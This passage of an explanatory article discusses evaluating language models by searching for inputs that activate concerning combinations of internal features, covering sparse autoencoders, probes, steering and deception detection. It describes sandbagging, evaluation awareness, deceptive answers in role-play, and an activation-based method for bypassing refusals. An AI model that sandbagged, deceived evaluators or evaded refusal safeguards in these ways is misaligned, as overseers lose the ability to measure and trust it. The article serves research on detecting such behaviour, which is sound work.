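# Evaluating AI models by searching for inputs that activate concerning combinations of internal features

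## The proposal and the concepts it rests on

Developers and outside assessors run safety evaluations to find out whether an AI model might cause harm. Nearly all of these tests are behavioural, meaning the assessor gives the model an input and judges its output. In red-teaming, the adversarial form, people or programs search for inputs that make the model produce something bad. A less developed idea is to choose inputs by their effects inside the model. The assessor picks several internal features, each of which researchers take to represent a concept such as "being tested" or "withholding information", and searches for a text that activates all of them at once, even if the model's output looks harmless.

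Evaluators look inside a model because different processes can produce the same answer. Suppose an assessor asks a model to write a program that breaks into a server, and the model returns code that does not work. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but underperform because the prompt looks like an exam, which researchers call sandbagging. A grader who sees only the broken code gives the same score in both cases. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list behaviours that tests of inputs and outputs may miss, including sandbagging, deceiving users, and sycophancy, meaning dishonest answers fitted to what the user already believes. They expect internal checks to matter more as models grow more capable, especially where training rewards a model for seeming to have the properties being evaluated.

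### Sharkey's proposal

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, proposed the idea in April 2024 as part of a longer research plan in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained neural network performs. He listed evaluations based on a model's internals as one of the field's possible applications and divided them into red-teaming and benchmarking.

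For red-teaming, Sharkey described a search over inputs and a search over features. In the search over inputs, evaluators "could try to find inputs that lead to concerning combinations of features", such as inputs that elicit deception which behavioural tests alone would not have detected. The inputs that cause a worrying activation may be hard to enumerate in a large network, so in the search over features, evaluators instead look for features in earlier layers that activate a worrying later feature or output. They can then use those earlier features to find still earlier ones, and Sharkey suggested they might be able to work all the way back to an input.

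A conventional benchmark is a standard list of inputs with a criterion for the right output. Sharkey's version also uses a fixed list of inputs, but it applies the criterion to the activations, so a model passes an item if the input produces the right kind of internal activity. Such a benchmark can show how a model processes cases that somebody has already thought of, whereas red-teaming is meant to search for unanticipated ones.

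The proposal is a few sentences long. It contains no procedure, no definition of "concerning" and no experiment. As of October 2026, no published study is known to have searched a frontier language model for a named combination of this kind. The proposal came at the end of a long list of other work. Sharkey wanted better tools for finding features, then versions of networks that compute directly in terms of features, then a way of grouping features into larger circuits, then automated descriptions of each feature's causes and effects. He did not think the whole list had to be finished first. He thought work on the applications could begin within about six months, well before his target dates for the other work.

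### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates a token's vector partly by drawing on earlier tokens. The numbers in a token's vector after a given layer are its activations at that layer. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The smallest one they use has 28 layers, so a 100-token text gives 2,800 vectors. Also recording the outputs of the two parts inside each layer, attention (which moves information between tokens) and the MLP (which transforms each token's vector on its own), gives more. People using a chat window see only inputs and outputs, so an assessor who wants to examine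 activations needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations.

It would be convenient if each neuron, each single number in the vector, stood for one thing. In large language models that seems to be rare, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed; many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues think of a feature as a direction in the space of activations instead. If two features are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation vector is

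$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2.$$

The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways. Only the step from strengths to vector is a plain sum.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Because the directions overlap slightly, an active feature also produces a little activity along the directions of other features, which is called interference. A network can tolerate interference if its features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

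Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the trade-off in a tiny network with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same change through the matrix $W^TW$, whose off-diagonal entries record how much each feature overlaps with every other. These entries are close to zero when the network has room to spare and become substantial as it packs features more tightly. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

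Interference between features stays small because few are active together, but a search for combinations tries to activate several chosen features at the same token, which weakens that condition. Elhage and colleagues note that when too many features are present, their contributions can add up to a vector that more than one set of features could explain. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and tentatively favoured one, and Sharkey and colleagues still had no satisfying formal definition in 2025. In practice, a feature is a direction, or some other unit in the activations, that researchers take to represent one concept.

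### Sparse autoencoders

If feature directions do not line up with neurons, somebody has to find them. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns from activations recorded while the model reads a large body of text. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero number by a stored direction and adds up the results to get an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector. The stored directions make up the dictionary, and one item in the dictionary is a latent. In a shortened notation, the two steps that He and colleagues set out are

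$$f = \sigma(Ex + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Df + c,$$

where $E$ and $D$ are tables of learned weights (the columns of $D$ are the stored directions), $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i| .$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and its approximation. The right-hand term is the sparsity loss, which grows with the total strength of the active latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight.

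An invented case with vectors of only three numbers shows what the decomposition does. Let the dictionary contain the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), with the label "being tested", and the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), with the label "withholding information". Both have length 1. Suppose the activation vector at some token is (3, 5.2, 1.6). Then

$$(3,\ 5.2,\ 1.6) = 5 \times (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2 \times (0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8),$$

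so "being tested" is active at strength 5 and "withholding information" at strength 2. An evaluator who is looking for the combination sets a threshold for each feature, and an input counts as a hit if every feature passes its own. With both thresholds at 3, this text is not a hit.

A cruder measurement is to project the vector onto each direction, by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This gives 5.96 for "being tested" and 4.4 for "withholding information", so the same text now passes both thresholds. The two directions overlap (multiplying them together in the same way gives 0.48), so each result includes part of the other feature's strength. The encoder has to learn to undo that overlap. In a real model, most overlaps are far smaller than 0.48, but there are thousands of them.

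Training on this loss favours readings that are too low, a defect that Sharkey's plan listed among the problems to fix. In the same example, an encoder that returned exactly 5 and 2 would have a reconstruction loss of zero and, with $\lambda$ at 1, a total loss of 7. One that returned 4.8 and 1.9 would have a reconstruction loss of about 0.07 but a lower total, about 6.77. He and colleagues use a sparsity loss that counts the active latents, regardless of how strongly they are active. Both encoders would then have the same sparsity loss, so the accurate one would have the lower total. Their SAEs also learn a separate cut-off for each latent and treat anything below it as zero, which gives an evaluator at least a natural lower limit for calling a latent active.

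For the smallest Qwen3 model, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with a target of 80 or 160 active at a time. Eighty active latents form 3,160 pairs, so it is ordinary for two latents to be active together, and an evaluator has to explain why a particular pair is concerning. Each layer also needs its own SAE. Training them takes a lot of compute, and for the largest of the three models, with 8 billion parameters, the release covers only the first nine layers. An evaluator looking for a combination of one feature early in the network and another near its end needs a way to read features at both places.

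### Labels, probes and steering

An SAE's latents come without labels. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they have in common, a task they now often give to a language model. They check the label by testing whether a person or a model can use it to predict the latent's activity on other text. This tests how well the label describes the text that activates the latent, but not how the latent affects the rest of the computation. Researchers also disagree about how far to trust the labels.

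To build a probe, a researcher starts with a concept, gathers labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the model's activations alone. If the classifier is linear, its weights form a direction, which an evaluator can include in a combination alongside SAE latents. Sharkey and colleagues see two main difficulties with probes. Someone has to define the concept well enough to label data for it, so probes find only what researchers were already looking for. Probes also detect correlations, so a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output.

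Steering tests whether a feature influences a model's output by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. He and colleagues used it to study refusal. They paired a request for instructions on hacking into a secure computer system with a reply that declined, and ran the activations on the reply through an SAE. They chose candidates from the latents that were strongly active on many of the reply's tokens, then added them back while the model answered other requests, to try to make it refuse both harmful and harmless ones. Some of the latents did push the Qwen3 models towards refusing. He and colleagues counted any answer with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so their score measures wording. The result is still causal evidence, which a feature's label cannot provide, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the same latents when it refuses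 without steering.

### What the 2025 review considered feasible

In January 2025 Sharkey returned to the subject as lead author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 28 co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several universities and elsewhere. The review, which also appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that year, takes a less cautious view of evaluations than the 2024 plan. It describes white-box evaluations as "likely feasible today", despite the shortcomings of the methods for finding and describing features.

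They argue that a warning sign need not explain the behaviour it warns of. It may be hard to tell a feature that merely recognises deception from a mechanism that causes it, but a method that flags both will also catch the mechanism. An evaluator also doesn't have to describe the entire network, because descriptions of the components active in the worrying situations might be enough. Even an unreliable interpretation can suggest a hypothesis to check by other means. These arguments seem right, but they make the method feasible by accepting false alarms. A model summarising a crime novel will presumably have good reason to activate features for deception. Searching for several features active together is one way to reduce false alarms, if the chosen combination distinguishes a model that is deceiving someone from one that is reading about deception.

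Sharkey and colleagues also thought that the feature-level understanding of the time was enough to make red-teaming with the help of internals possible. They cite the "refusal direction" that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models, which helps cause those models to refuse harmful requests. Lin and colleagues then searched for inputs that keep the activations as far as possible from that direction, in order to bypass the refusals. Like Sharkey's proposal, this method searches for inputs that change an internal quantity. It differs in that it uses a single direction, pushes that direction down, and aims to produce harmful output.

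Other uses needed better methods. One is to flag a model that reaches its answer by an abnormal mechanism, even when nobody can describe the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues consider SAEs a poor fit for this because SAEs identify active latents, while the mechanisms lie in the network's parameters. A stronger aim is to show that no mechanism in a model would lead it to misbehave deliberately, which would take substantial progress both in splitting networks into parts and in describing those parts. Narrower claims, such as that a model contains nothing related to bioweapons, might be possible sooner. Developers who want to use SAEs in a formal argument that a system is safe face the difficulty of validating that the learned features capture every concerning pattern of reasoning. An evaluator could therefore find it useful to discover an input that activates a concerning combination of features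 well before failing to find one would be reassuring.

Developers have since added white-box analysis to their testing. The system card (the published test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, describes white-box analyses, including large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion. Early versions of the model had also done visibly reckless and deceptive things, so behaviour alone gave some warning. This monitoring reads activations on existing transcripts, so it is closer to Sharkey's benchmarks than to a search for new inputs.

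### The doubt about sparse autoencoders

Sharkey's 2024 plan relied heavily on SAEs, and a commenter on the post objected that it seemed to assume they work. The commenter thought the evidence left this unclear and offered to bet that mild improvements to SAEs would not let researchers write short, humanly understandable explanations of a model's components that recover more than 75 per cent of the training compute. To score an explanation, researchers replace the real component with the explanation's predictions, measure how much worse the model performs, and estimate how much compute would be enough to train a model of that lower quality. The commenter wanted to see either a practical task on which SAEs prove useful or a convincing explanation of one small part of a realistic language model. The commenter was also unsure whether superposition is the right way to think about networks, but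 thought it was probably true in part.

Sharkey conceded that the rest of his plan suggested progress was possible with SAEs, though he was not totally convinced they were the final answer and noted that the plan had called for better methods. He defended them as the best method then available for the field's more ambitious aims, arguing that researchers still learn something about networks from imperfect tools. The commenter remained doubtful, putting the chance of full success for this kind of interpretability at about 5 per cent before AI greatly speeds up the research. He expected that a complete manual for a 10-terabyte model might itself run to 10 terabytes, or some 10 million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Sharkey suggested that AI systems would do most of the work. A result in the 2025 review gives the commenter's doubt some support. When reconstructions from a 16-million-latent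 dictionary replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model performed like one with a tenth of its pretraining compute. That loss comes from the reconstruction alone, before anyone tries to describe the latents in words.

Another of Sharkey's replies, which bears more directly on evaluations, was that how accurate an explanation has to be depends on its use. To audit a model for deception, an evaluator may need only to identify the circuits for deception and detect when they are active, which might mean explaining 0.0001 per cent of the network. To train a model against an interpretability tool without the model learning to represent the same things in a form the tool cannot read, a developer might need to understand nearly all of the network. The 0.0001 per cent figure was an illustration, and nobody had measured it. If it is even roughly right, a dictionary that reconstructs a model badly overall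 could still contain a good detector for deception. The circuits for deception would have to be compact, however, and lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary captures.

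## What counts as a concerning combination of features

Searching for several features at once can screen out false alarms such as the crime novel, but only if the evaluator states the combination precisely enough for a program to check. The evaluator also needs an argument, which no program can supply, that finding the combination would be cause for concern.

### A definition that a program can check

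Write $a_i(t)$ for the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ of a text, read at whichever layer the evaluator has chosen for that feature, and $\theta_i$ for the feature's threshold. Under a strict rule, the text is a hit if there is a single token $t$ at which

$$a_i(t) \ge \theta_i \quad \text{for every feature } i \text{ in the combination.}$$

A looser rule lets each feature pass its threshold at a token of its own:

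$$\max_t a_i(t) \ge \theta_i \quad \text{for every feature } i.$$

The strict rule, which requires all the features to be active on the same token, can miss a real connection. A model might represent "being tested" while it reads the opening instructions and "withholding information" 300 tokens later, while it writes its answer, with attention carrying information from the earlier tokens to the later ones. The loose rule, which allows the features to be active anywhere in the text, would catch that case, but it would also count a long document in which the two features are active in unrelated passages. A compromise is to require every feature to pass its threshold within a window of, say, 20 tokens.

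The choice of layers matters because information in a language model flows from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. In a fixed text, a feature at layer 10 and token 40 can influence one at layer 20 and token 300, but not the reverse. Two features at the same layer and token cannot influence each other there, although a later layer may use both. An evaluator who thinks one feature influences another should therefore specify their order in the definition. The definition should also say whether features active on the user's message count, or only those active on the model's reply.

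Thresholds need a common scale, since one feature may peak at 4 and another at 60. Evaluators can divide each activation by the feature's highest value on a reference set of texts, or replace it with its percentile among that feature's non-zero activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of Anthropic's work on labelling features in one of its Claude models, gives a reason to set thresholds high. It estimates, by eye from a graph, that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits only the strongest activations of that feature, less than 10 per cent of the total, and that the rest occur on text unrelated to the bridge. On a percentile scale, the threshold for this feature would have to be above 0.9. This is a rough reading of one feature, but if others are similar, the cut-off built into an SAE is far too low to serve as a threshold.

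### Scores for near misses

A search needs a score that shows which of two failed texts came closer to being a hit, because a yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish between them. Three simple scores for a pair of normalised activations are the sum, the product and the minimum.

| Activations | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
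| (0.9, 0.4) | 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 |

The sum of two features' activations is the same for (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (1.0, 0), although the second feature is barely active in the second pair and absent in the third. An increase in either feature adds the same amount to the sum, regardless of the other's activation, so a search will raise whichever is easier to raise. If exam questions readily activate "being tested" and few texts activate "withholding information", the search will return exam questions. The problem gets worse if the search finds texts that activate a feature more strongly than anything in the reference set. With both thresholds at 0.5, a text at (1.6, 0) has a higher sum than one at (0.7, 0.7), although only the latter passes both thresholds.

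With the product, the gain from raising one feature is proportional to the strength of the other. At (0.9, 0.1), adding 0.1 to the weak feature raises the product by 0.09, while adding 0.1 to the strong one raises it by only 0.01. The minimum rises only when the weaker feature does. The product is between the other two in strictness, as the last two rows of the table show. The minimum is higher for (0.5, 0.5) than for (0.9, 0.4), but the product is higher for (0.9, 0.4) because a strong feature can partly make up for a weak one.

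The minimum fits the definition of a hit most closely. If the evaluator divides each feature's activation by its threshold, the smallest ratio is at least 1 exactly when every feature passes. But the minimum is awkward to search with, because SAEs set weak activations to zero. Two texts that both fail to activate a feature get a minimum of zero, even if one came much closer to activating it. The product has the same problem. An evaluator can use any score to guide the search, as long as the separate thresholds decide what counts as a hit.

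### How often features are active together

Evaluators may also want to know whether a combination is unusual. Lift compares how often two features are active together with how often that would happen if they were independent:

$$\text{lift}(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}.$$

Suppose one feature is active at 1 token in 1,000 and another at 1 in 2,000. If they were independent, both would be active at 1 token in 2,000,000, or 0.5 times per million tokens. If an evaluator counts 50 joint activations per million, the lift is 50 / 0.5 = 100. The lift for this pair cannot exceed 1,000, because the rarer feature is active only 500 times per million tokens.

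The rate has to be based on the same rule that defines a hit. If the activations in this example were scattered at random through texts of 10,000 tokens, about 99 per cent of the texts would contain both features somewhere, but only about 1 text in 200 would contain them at the same token. If a hit only required both features to appear somewhere in the text, it would be almost worthless as evidence, even though both features are rare.

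Features can be active together for many innocent reasons, so high lift alone is not a reason for concern. Features for invoices and for payment deadlines will have a high lift in any large collection of text, because the two topics often appear together. An SAE may also split one concept between two latents, which then tend to be active together. High lift can also arise by chance. If two independent features are expected to be active together 0.5 times in a sample of a million tokens, about 1.4 per cent of such samples will contain three or more joint activations, which gives a lift of at least 6. Among 2 billion unrelated pairs with these rates, nearly 30 million would reach that lift.

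Lift also depends on the texts in the sample. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes could separate evaluation prompts from real deployment prompts and correctly classified current safety evaluations as evaluations. If "being tested" is active on 95 per cent of the prompts in a safety test, its lift with any other feature, counted by prompt, cannot exceed about 1.05. An evaluator who measured lift only on safety tests would conclude that the feature does not activate with any other feature much more often than chance.

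A combination with low lift can still be concerning. A model that hides something only in rare circumstances will produce few or no joint activations in ordinary text. A lift of zero in the sample doesn't show whether the features activate together on other inputs, which are the ones a search is supposed to find.

### The argument for concern

Suppose a search returns a text on which "being tested" and "withholding information" both pass their thresholds in the model's reply. To conclude that the model is hiding its abilities from the evaluator, somebody has to defend three premises:

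1. Each feature means what its label says, on this text and at this strength.
2. The model uses the features together, so that some later step depends on both.
3. That use is unsafe.

A feature's label can be wrong, and a label that fits the examples that activate it most strongly may not fit the unusual text that a search finds. If a feature labeled "withholding information" actually tracks short answers, its activation doesn't show that the model is withholding anything.

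Two features can be active at the same token and feed unrelated computations, so an evaluator needs an experiment to show that the model uses them together. The evaluator can delete each feature in turn by setting its activation to zero, then delete both. For example, a model might fail a task in 60 per cent of runs with both features active. If deleting either feature alone reduces the failure rate to 10 per cent, and deleting both reduces it no further, the extra failures depend on both features being active. If deleting either one reduces the rate to 35 per cent and deleting both reduces it to 10 per cent, each feature adds 25 percentage points on its own, and the evaluator has no evidence that the model uses them together.

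Whether a combination of features is concerning depends on the situation. In a test of confidentiality, for example, the instructions may tell a model to keep a password from the user. A model that recognizes the test and follows the instructions could activate features for both recognizing tests and withholding information, even though it is behaving as it should.

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a LessWrong post, identifies a difficulty that affects all three premises. Calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and intentions, while interpretability researchers study its internal mechanisms. Someone who labels a latent "deception" has moved from describing mechanisms to describing beliefs and intentions without justifying the step.

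### Four hard cases

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss how to label examples of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in somebody to achieve some outcome. The examples they find hard to label are also good tests of the argument above.

A model writing a novel about a liar may have to represent what the character knows, what he says and what his victim believes. The feature labels could all be right, and the model could be using the features together, without any real person being misled. Smith and colleagues discuss an item from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, that casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its posture and unwavering gaze.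 MASK would count the reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene to be real, and when they asked it who would write the benchmark's prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. However, they point out that asking a model about realism may be what makes it consider the question. An evaluator could count the combination as concerning only when a "fiction" feature is inactive, but that would also excuse a model that treats a real job as a story.

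A model that explains how a false invoice fools an accounts department has to represent both the trick and the victim's mistaken belief. It does so throughout its own reply, so excluding the user's tokens won't filter out this case. Many of the same features will presumably be active if the model drafts the false invoice for a customer. The two cases differ in how the text is used, and the evaluator may have to read the output to tell them apart.

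A model looks more like it is lying if it represents the right answer but gives a different one. A reader's reply to *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* mentions research in which a model evaluated whether a statement was true separately from deciding whether to lie about it. If that holds generally, which the reader doesn't claim, an evaluator could search for inputs that activate both a "this statement is false" feature and an "assert this statement" feature. Smith and colleagues think that a detector for known falsehoods would catch all strategic deception, because deception requires the ability to knowingly say something false. That seems too strong, since people also mislead each other with true statements.

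Such a detector would also flag much that isn't deception. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice. It may have learned to respond to the name this way without aiming to make Alice believe anything, or it may have learned to treat her name as changing which answer is right. They also told Gemma 3 27B that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a bioweapon, and that it should reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to do. A model's own view can also change with the prompt. When the instructions told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it was very hard to talk out of the claim, and Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed what it believed.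 An evaluator should therefore read the "right answer" feature on the suspicious input itself instead of assuming that the answer to a neutral prompt still applies.

The last case is a model that performs badly while representing that it is being tested. If models can recognise most tests, this combination will appear whenever a weak model takes a hard one. The evaluator has to find out whether the score would improve if the model did not represent the test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, another LessWrong post, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which subtracting an evaluation-awareness direction from the activations raised the model's measured rate of misalignment from 0 to 8 per cent. The experiment measured conduct, but the same procedure would work for skill. If removing the direction raised a model's success at a coding task from 20 to 70 per cent, sandbagging would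 be a far better explanation than inability. If the score stayed at 20 per cent, either the combination was a false alarm or the model represents the test in some other way.

### Recognising deception and taking part in it

A feature may activate in response to deception in the text, whoever is responsible for it, or it may affect whether or how the model misleads somebody, or both. A list of the passages that activate the feature most strongly cannot distinguish these cases, because it shows only what activates the feature and not how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

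Deleting the feature while the model writes its reply is a better but imperfect test. Suppose a user asks for a scam letter. The model has to interpret the request before it can comply, so deleting a feature that merely recognises scams could also change the letter. It is more informative to delete the feature only while the model reads the request, then only while it writes, and compare the results. The most useful examples would be ones where the model misleads the user even though nobody has mentioned deception. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of this kind that they can confidently label.

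Smith and colleagues also consider what deception might look like inside a model. In the easiest case, some feature is active every time the model lies, either as a cause or a by-product of the lie. A by-product would be enough for a detector, in keeping with Sharkey's view that a warning sign needn't explain the behaviour, but it would not support a claim that the model uses the features together. In a harder case, there is no such feature. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line for another. Each move can result from the program's general search through possible positions, with no component that represents "discovered attack". They don't think language models work in exactly this way, but they do expect simpler, reflex-like kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms with little in common. If so,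 each kind would need its own combination, and an evaluator could test thoroughly for one and learn nothing about the others.

### Where lists of safety features come from

An evaluator needs features to choose from before defining a combination. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide one of the most detailed public lists in *Safe-SAIL*, published in the Findings of ACL. They trained SAEs with 20,480 latents each on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, and labelled 1,758 latents from five of the model's layers that relate to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

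They began with pairs of queries that were as similar as possible except for one concept. A description of a shooting game, for instance, says in one version that "terrorist organizations" have taken over a military camp and in the other that "enemy forces" have. With 10,000 such pairs, they could check which latents were active on queries with the concept but not on their partners. If a latent is active on $C$ of the $n$ queries that contain a concept and on $D$ of the partners that lack it, then

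$$\text{precision} = \frac{C}{C + D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{C}{n}.$$

To stay on the list, a latent needed precision above 0.75 and recall above 0.2. The recall threshold was set low because a latent usually represents a narrow part of a topic.

The precision figure applies to a set in which half the queries contain the concept. On that set, a latent that is active on 30 per cent of the queries with the concept and 6 per cent of those without it would have a precision of 0.83. At the same rates, its precision would be about 0.005 in a collection where 1 text in 1,000 contains the concept. Ordinary text may activate the latent less often than the matched queries without the concept do, but an evaluator should measure this before relying on the list.

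Language models wrote the labels, and Weng and colleagues scored each label by the correlation between the activations a model predicted from it and the latent's real activations. DeepSeek-R1 did best of the three labelling models they compared. Its labels had an average correlation of about 0.33, and 80 per cent scored above 0.2, the paper's threshold for calling a latent interpretable. These scores are modest for an argument that depends on what a feature means.

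The SAE's settings also affect which latents make the list. For one part of layer 17, an SAE that allowed 200 latents to be active at a time yielded 1,160 safety-related latents. One that allowed 1,000 yielded 264, and one that allowed 2,000 yielded none, even though it reconstructed the activations best. A concept may therefore be missing because the SAE missed it rather than because the model lacks it. Weng and colleagues found such a gap when they asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites. The model confidently classed OnlyFans as adult content while the three latents they were monitoring were barely active.

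Most of the evidence is correlational, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge, though they did steer the model with a few latents. Adding one for profanity raised the rate of unsafe replies to abusive queries from 0 to 97.8 per cent in English, but the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 49.8 to 38.0 per cent. This is good evidence that the profanity latent can affect replies, but we can infer little from it about the other 1,750 or so latents.

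The larger limitation for concerning combinations is the choice of topics. The list covers harmful content, and Weng and colleagues leave deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, to future work. Their method would be simple to apply to deception, but by comparing queries that mention lying with queries that don't, researchers would mostly find features the model uses to recognise lying. To find the features it uses to lie, they would need paired examples of the same model lying and telling the truth, reliably labelled.

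One of their case studies shows that alarming feature labels can be misleading. They traced the latents that were active when the model received a request about selling a child for sex. In English, latents for sexual exploitation and trafficking were strongly active, and the model refused. In Hindi, one of these latents fell from 0.62 to zero, others weakened, and the model gave a harmful answer. A search for strong activity in the exploitation latents would have favoured the English prompt, which the model handled safely. The concerning pattern occurred in Hindi, where the model represented the words of the request but not the crime they described. To search for that pattern, an evaluator would need to define a hit as including an upper limit on the activity of some features.

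### The number of combinations

A dictionary of 65,536 latents for one layer forms about 2.1 billion pairs and 47 trillion triples. Pairing its latents with those of another layer's dictionary of the same size adds about 4.3 billion pairs. At one second per combination, an evaluator would need 68 years to search for every pair within a single layer and about 1.5 million years to search for every triple.

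Restricting the search to latents with safety-related labels leaves far fewer combinations, but the 1,758 latents on Weng and colleagues' list still form 1,544,403 pairs and about 904 million triples. Many of those pairs would be unremarkable. For example, any report on a war might activate a latent for politics and one for violence. Computers can quickly count how often latents activate together in existing text, but searching for new text takes longer. Arguing from the labels that the model uses the latents together, and that this could cause harm, takes longer still because somebody has to do it separately for each combination. Evaluators therefore have to discard nearly all the possible combinations before they start searching.

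## Early demonstrations on image classifiers

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns its confidence in each of a fixed list of classes, such as "bee" or "fly". If a network may have wrongly learned to associate traffic lights with flies, someone can test this by pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee and seeing whether the answer changes. Between 2019 and 2023, several groups developed ways to find such associations and test them with images made for the purpose. This work came before Sharkey's proposal and was not looking for deception, but it is still the clearest case in which people found a wrong association in a network's internals and then built an input that confirmed it.

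### The activation atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the activations inside InceptionV1, a classifier known for winning a 2014 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons to many overlapping patches of a photograph, so each layer produces a grid of activation vectors, one per patch. To map a layer, Carter and colleagues took these steps:

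1. They ran a million training images through the network and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each.
2. They used UMAP, an algorithm that lays out long vectors on a flat page, to place similar vectors near each other.
3. They drew a grid over the page and averaged the vectors in each cell.
4. For each average, they generated a picture by adjusting an image step by step until it produced similar activations.
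5. They labelled each cell with the class that its activations most supported.

If $v$ is the average vector and $h$ is the vector that the adjusted image produces, the score in the fourth step is

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}},$$

which is the product $h \cdot v$ multiplied $n$ times by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The plain product would also reward an image for producing very strong activations in roughly the right direction, and the cosine gives the direction more weight. For the fifth step, they estimated the contribution of $h$ to a class with score $s_c$ as $h \cdot \nabla_h s_c$, the activation of each neuron times the rate at which the score rises with it. In the last layer they mapped, this is straightforward because the scores depend linearly on the activations. In earlier layers it is an approximation.

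The article's section on a single classification examines "fireboat". With everything else faded out, a layer some way before the last showed clusters for windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the background helped a lot to distinguish the two classes, since fireboats had water behind them and streetcars had buildings. So the network identified the class from a combination of features, several of which it also used for other classes. Carter and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand, and the section does not yet show the network failing.

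Carter and colleagues found the failures by comparing pairs of similar classes, plotting each activation by how much more it supported one class than the other. Between "snorkel" and "scuba diver", they noticed something round, shiny and metallic on the scuba side that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using a locomotive detector to recognise air tanks, and they exposed the mistake by adding a similar-looking object to a snorkelling photograph. Between "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found a detector that apparently responded both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Pasting noodles into a frying pan pushed the answer towards "wok", though less effectively,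 and they suspected that the training photographs showed noodles more often in woks.

The researchers then tested ten patches for each pair of classes on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. The second figure is more favorable because it gives each image several chances to be misclassified. They also compared the patches with squares of random noise, to check that a patch did more than cover up part of the whale. They acknowledge that patches computed specifically to fool a network work far more reliably. But they got the idea of putting a baseball on a whale from the map, and someone testing the classifier from outside would have had little reason to try it.

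Many class comparisons revealed no such patch, some of the pictures had no effect when pasted, and the tests covered only one network. The atlas also does little to help people think of new combinations, because it shows activations that occurred in the sampled images. The network could already recognize baseballs and whales, but a person had to think of combining them.

### Describing neurons with logical formulas

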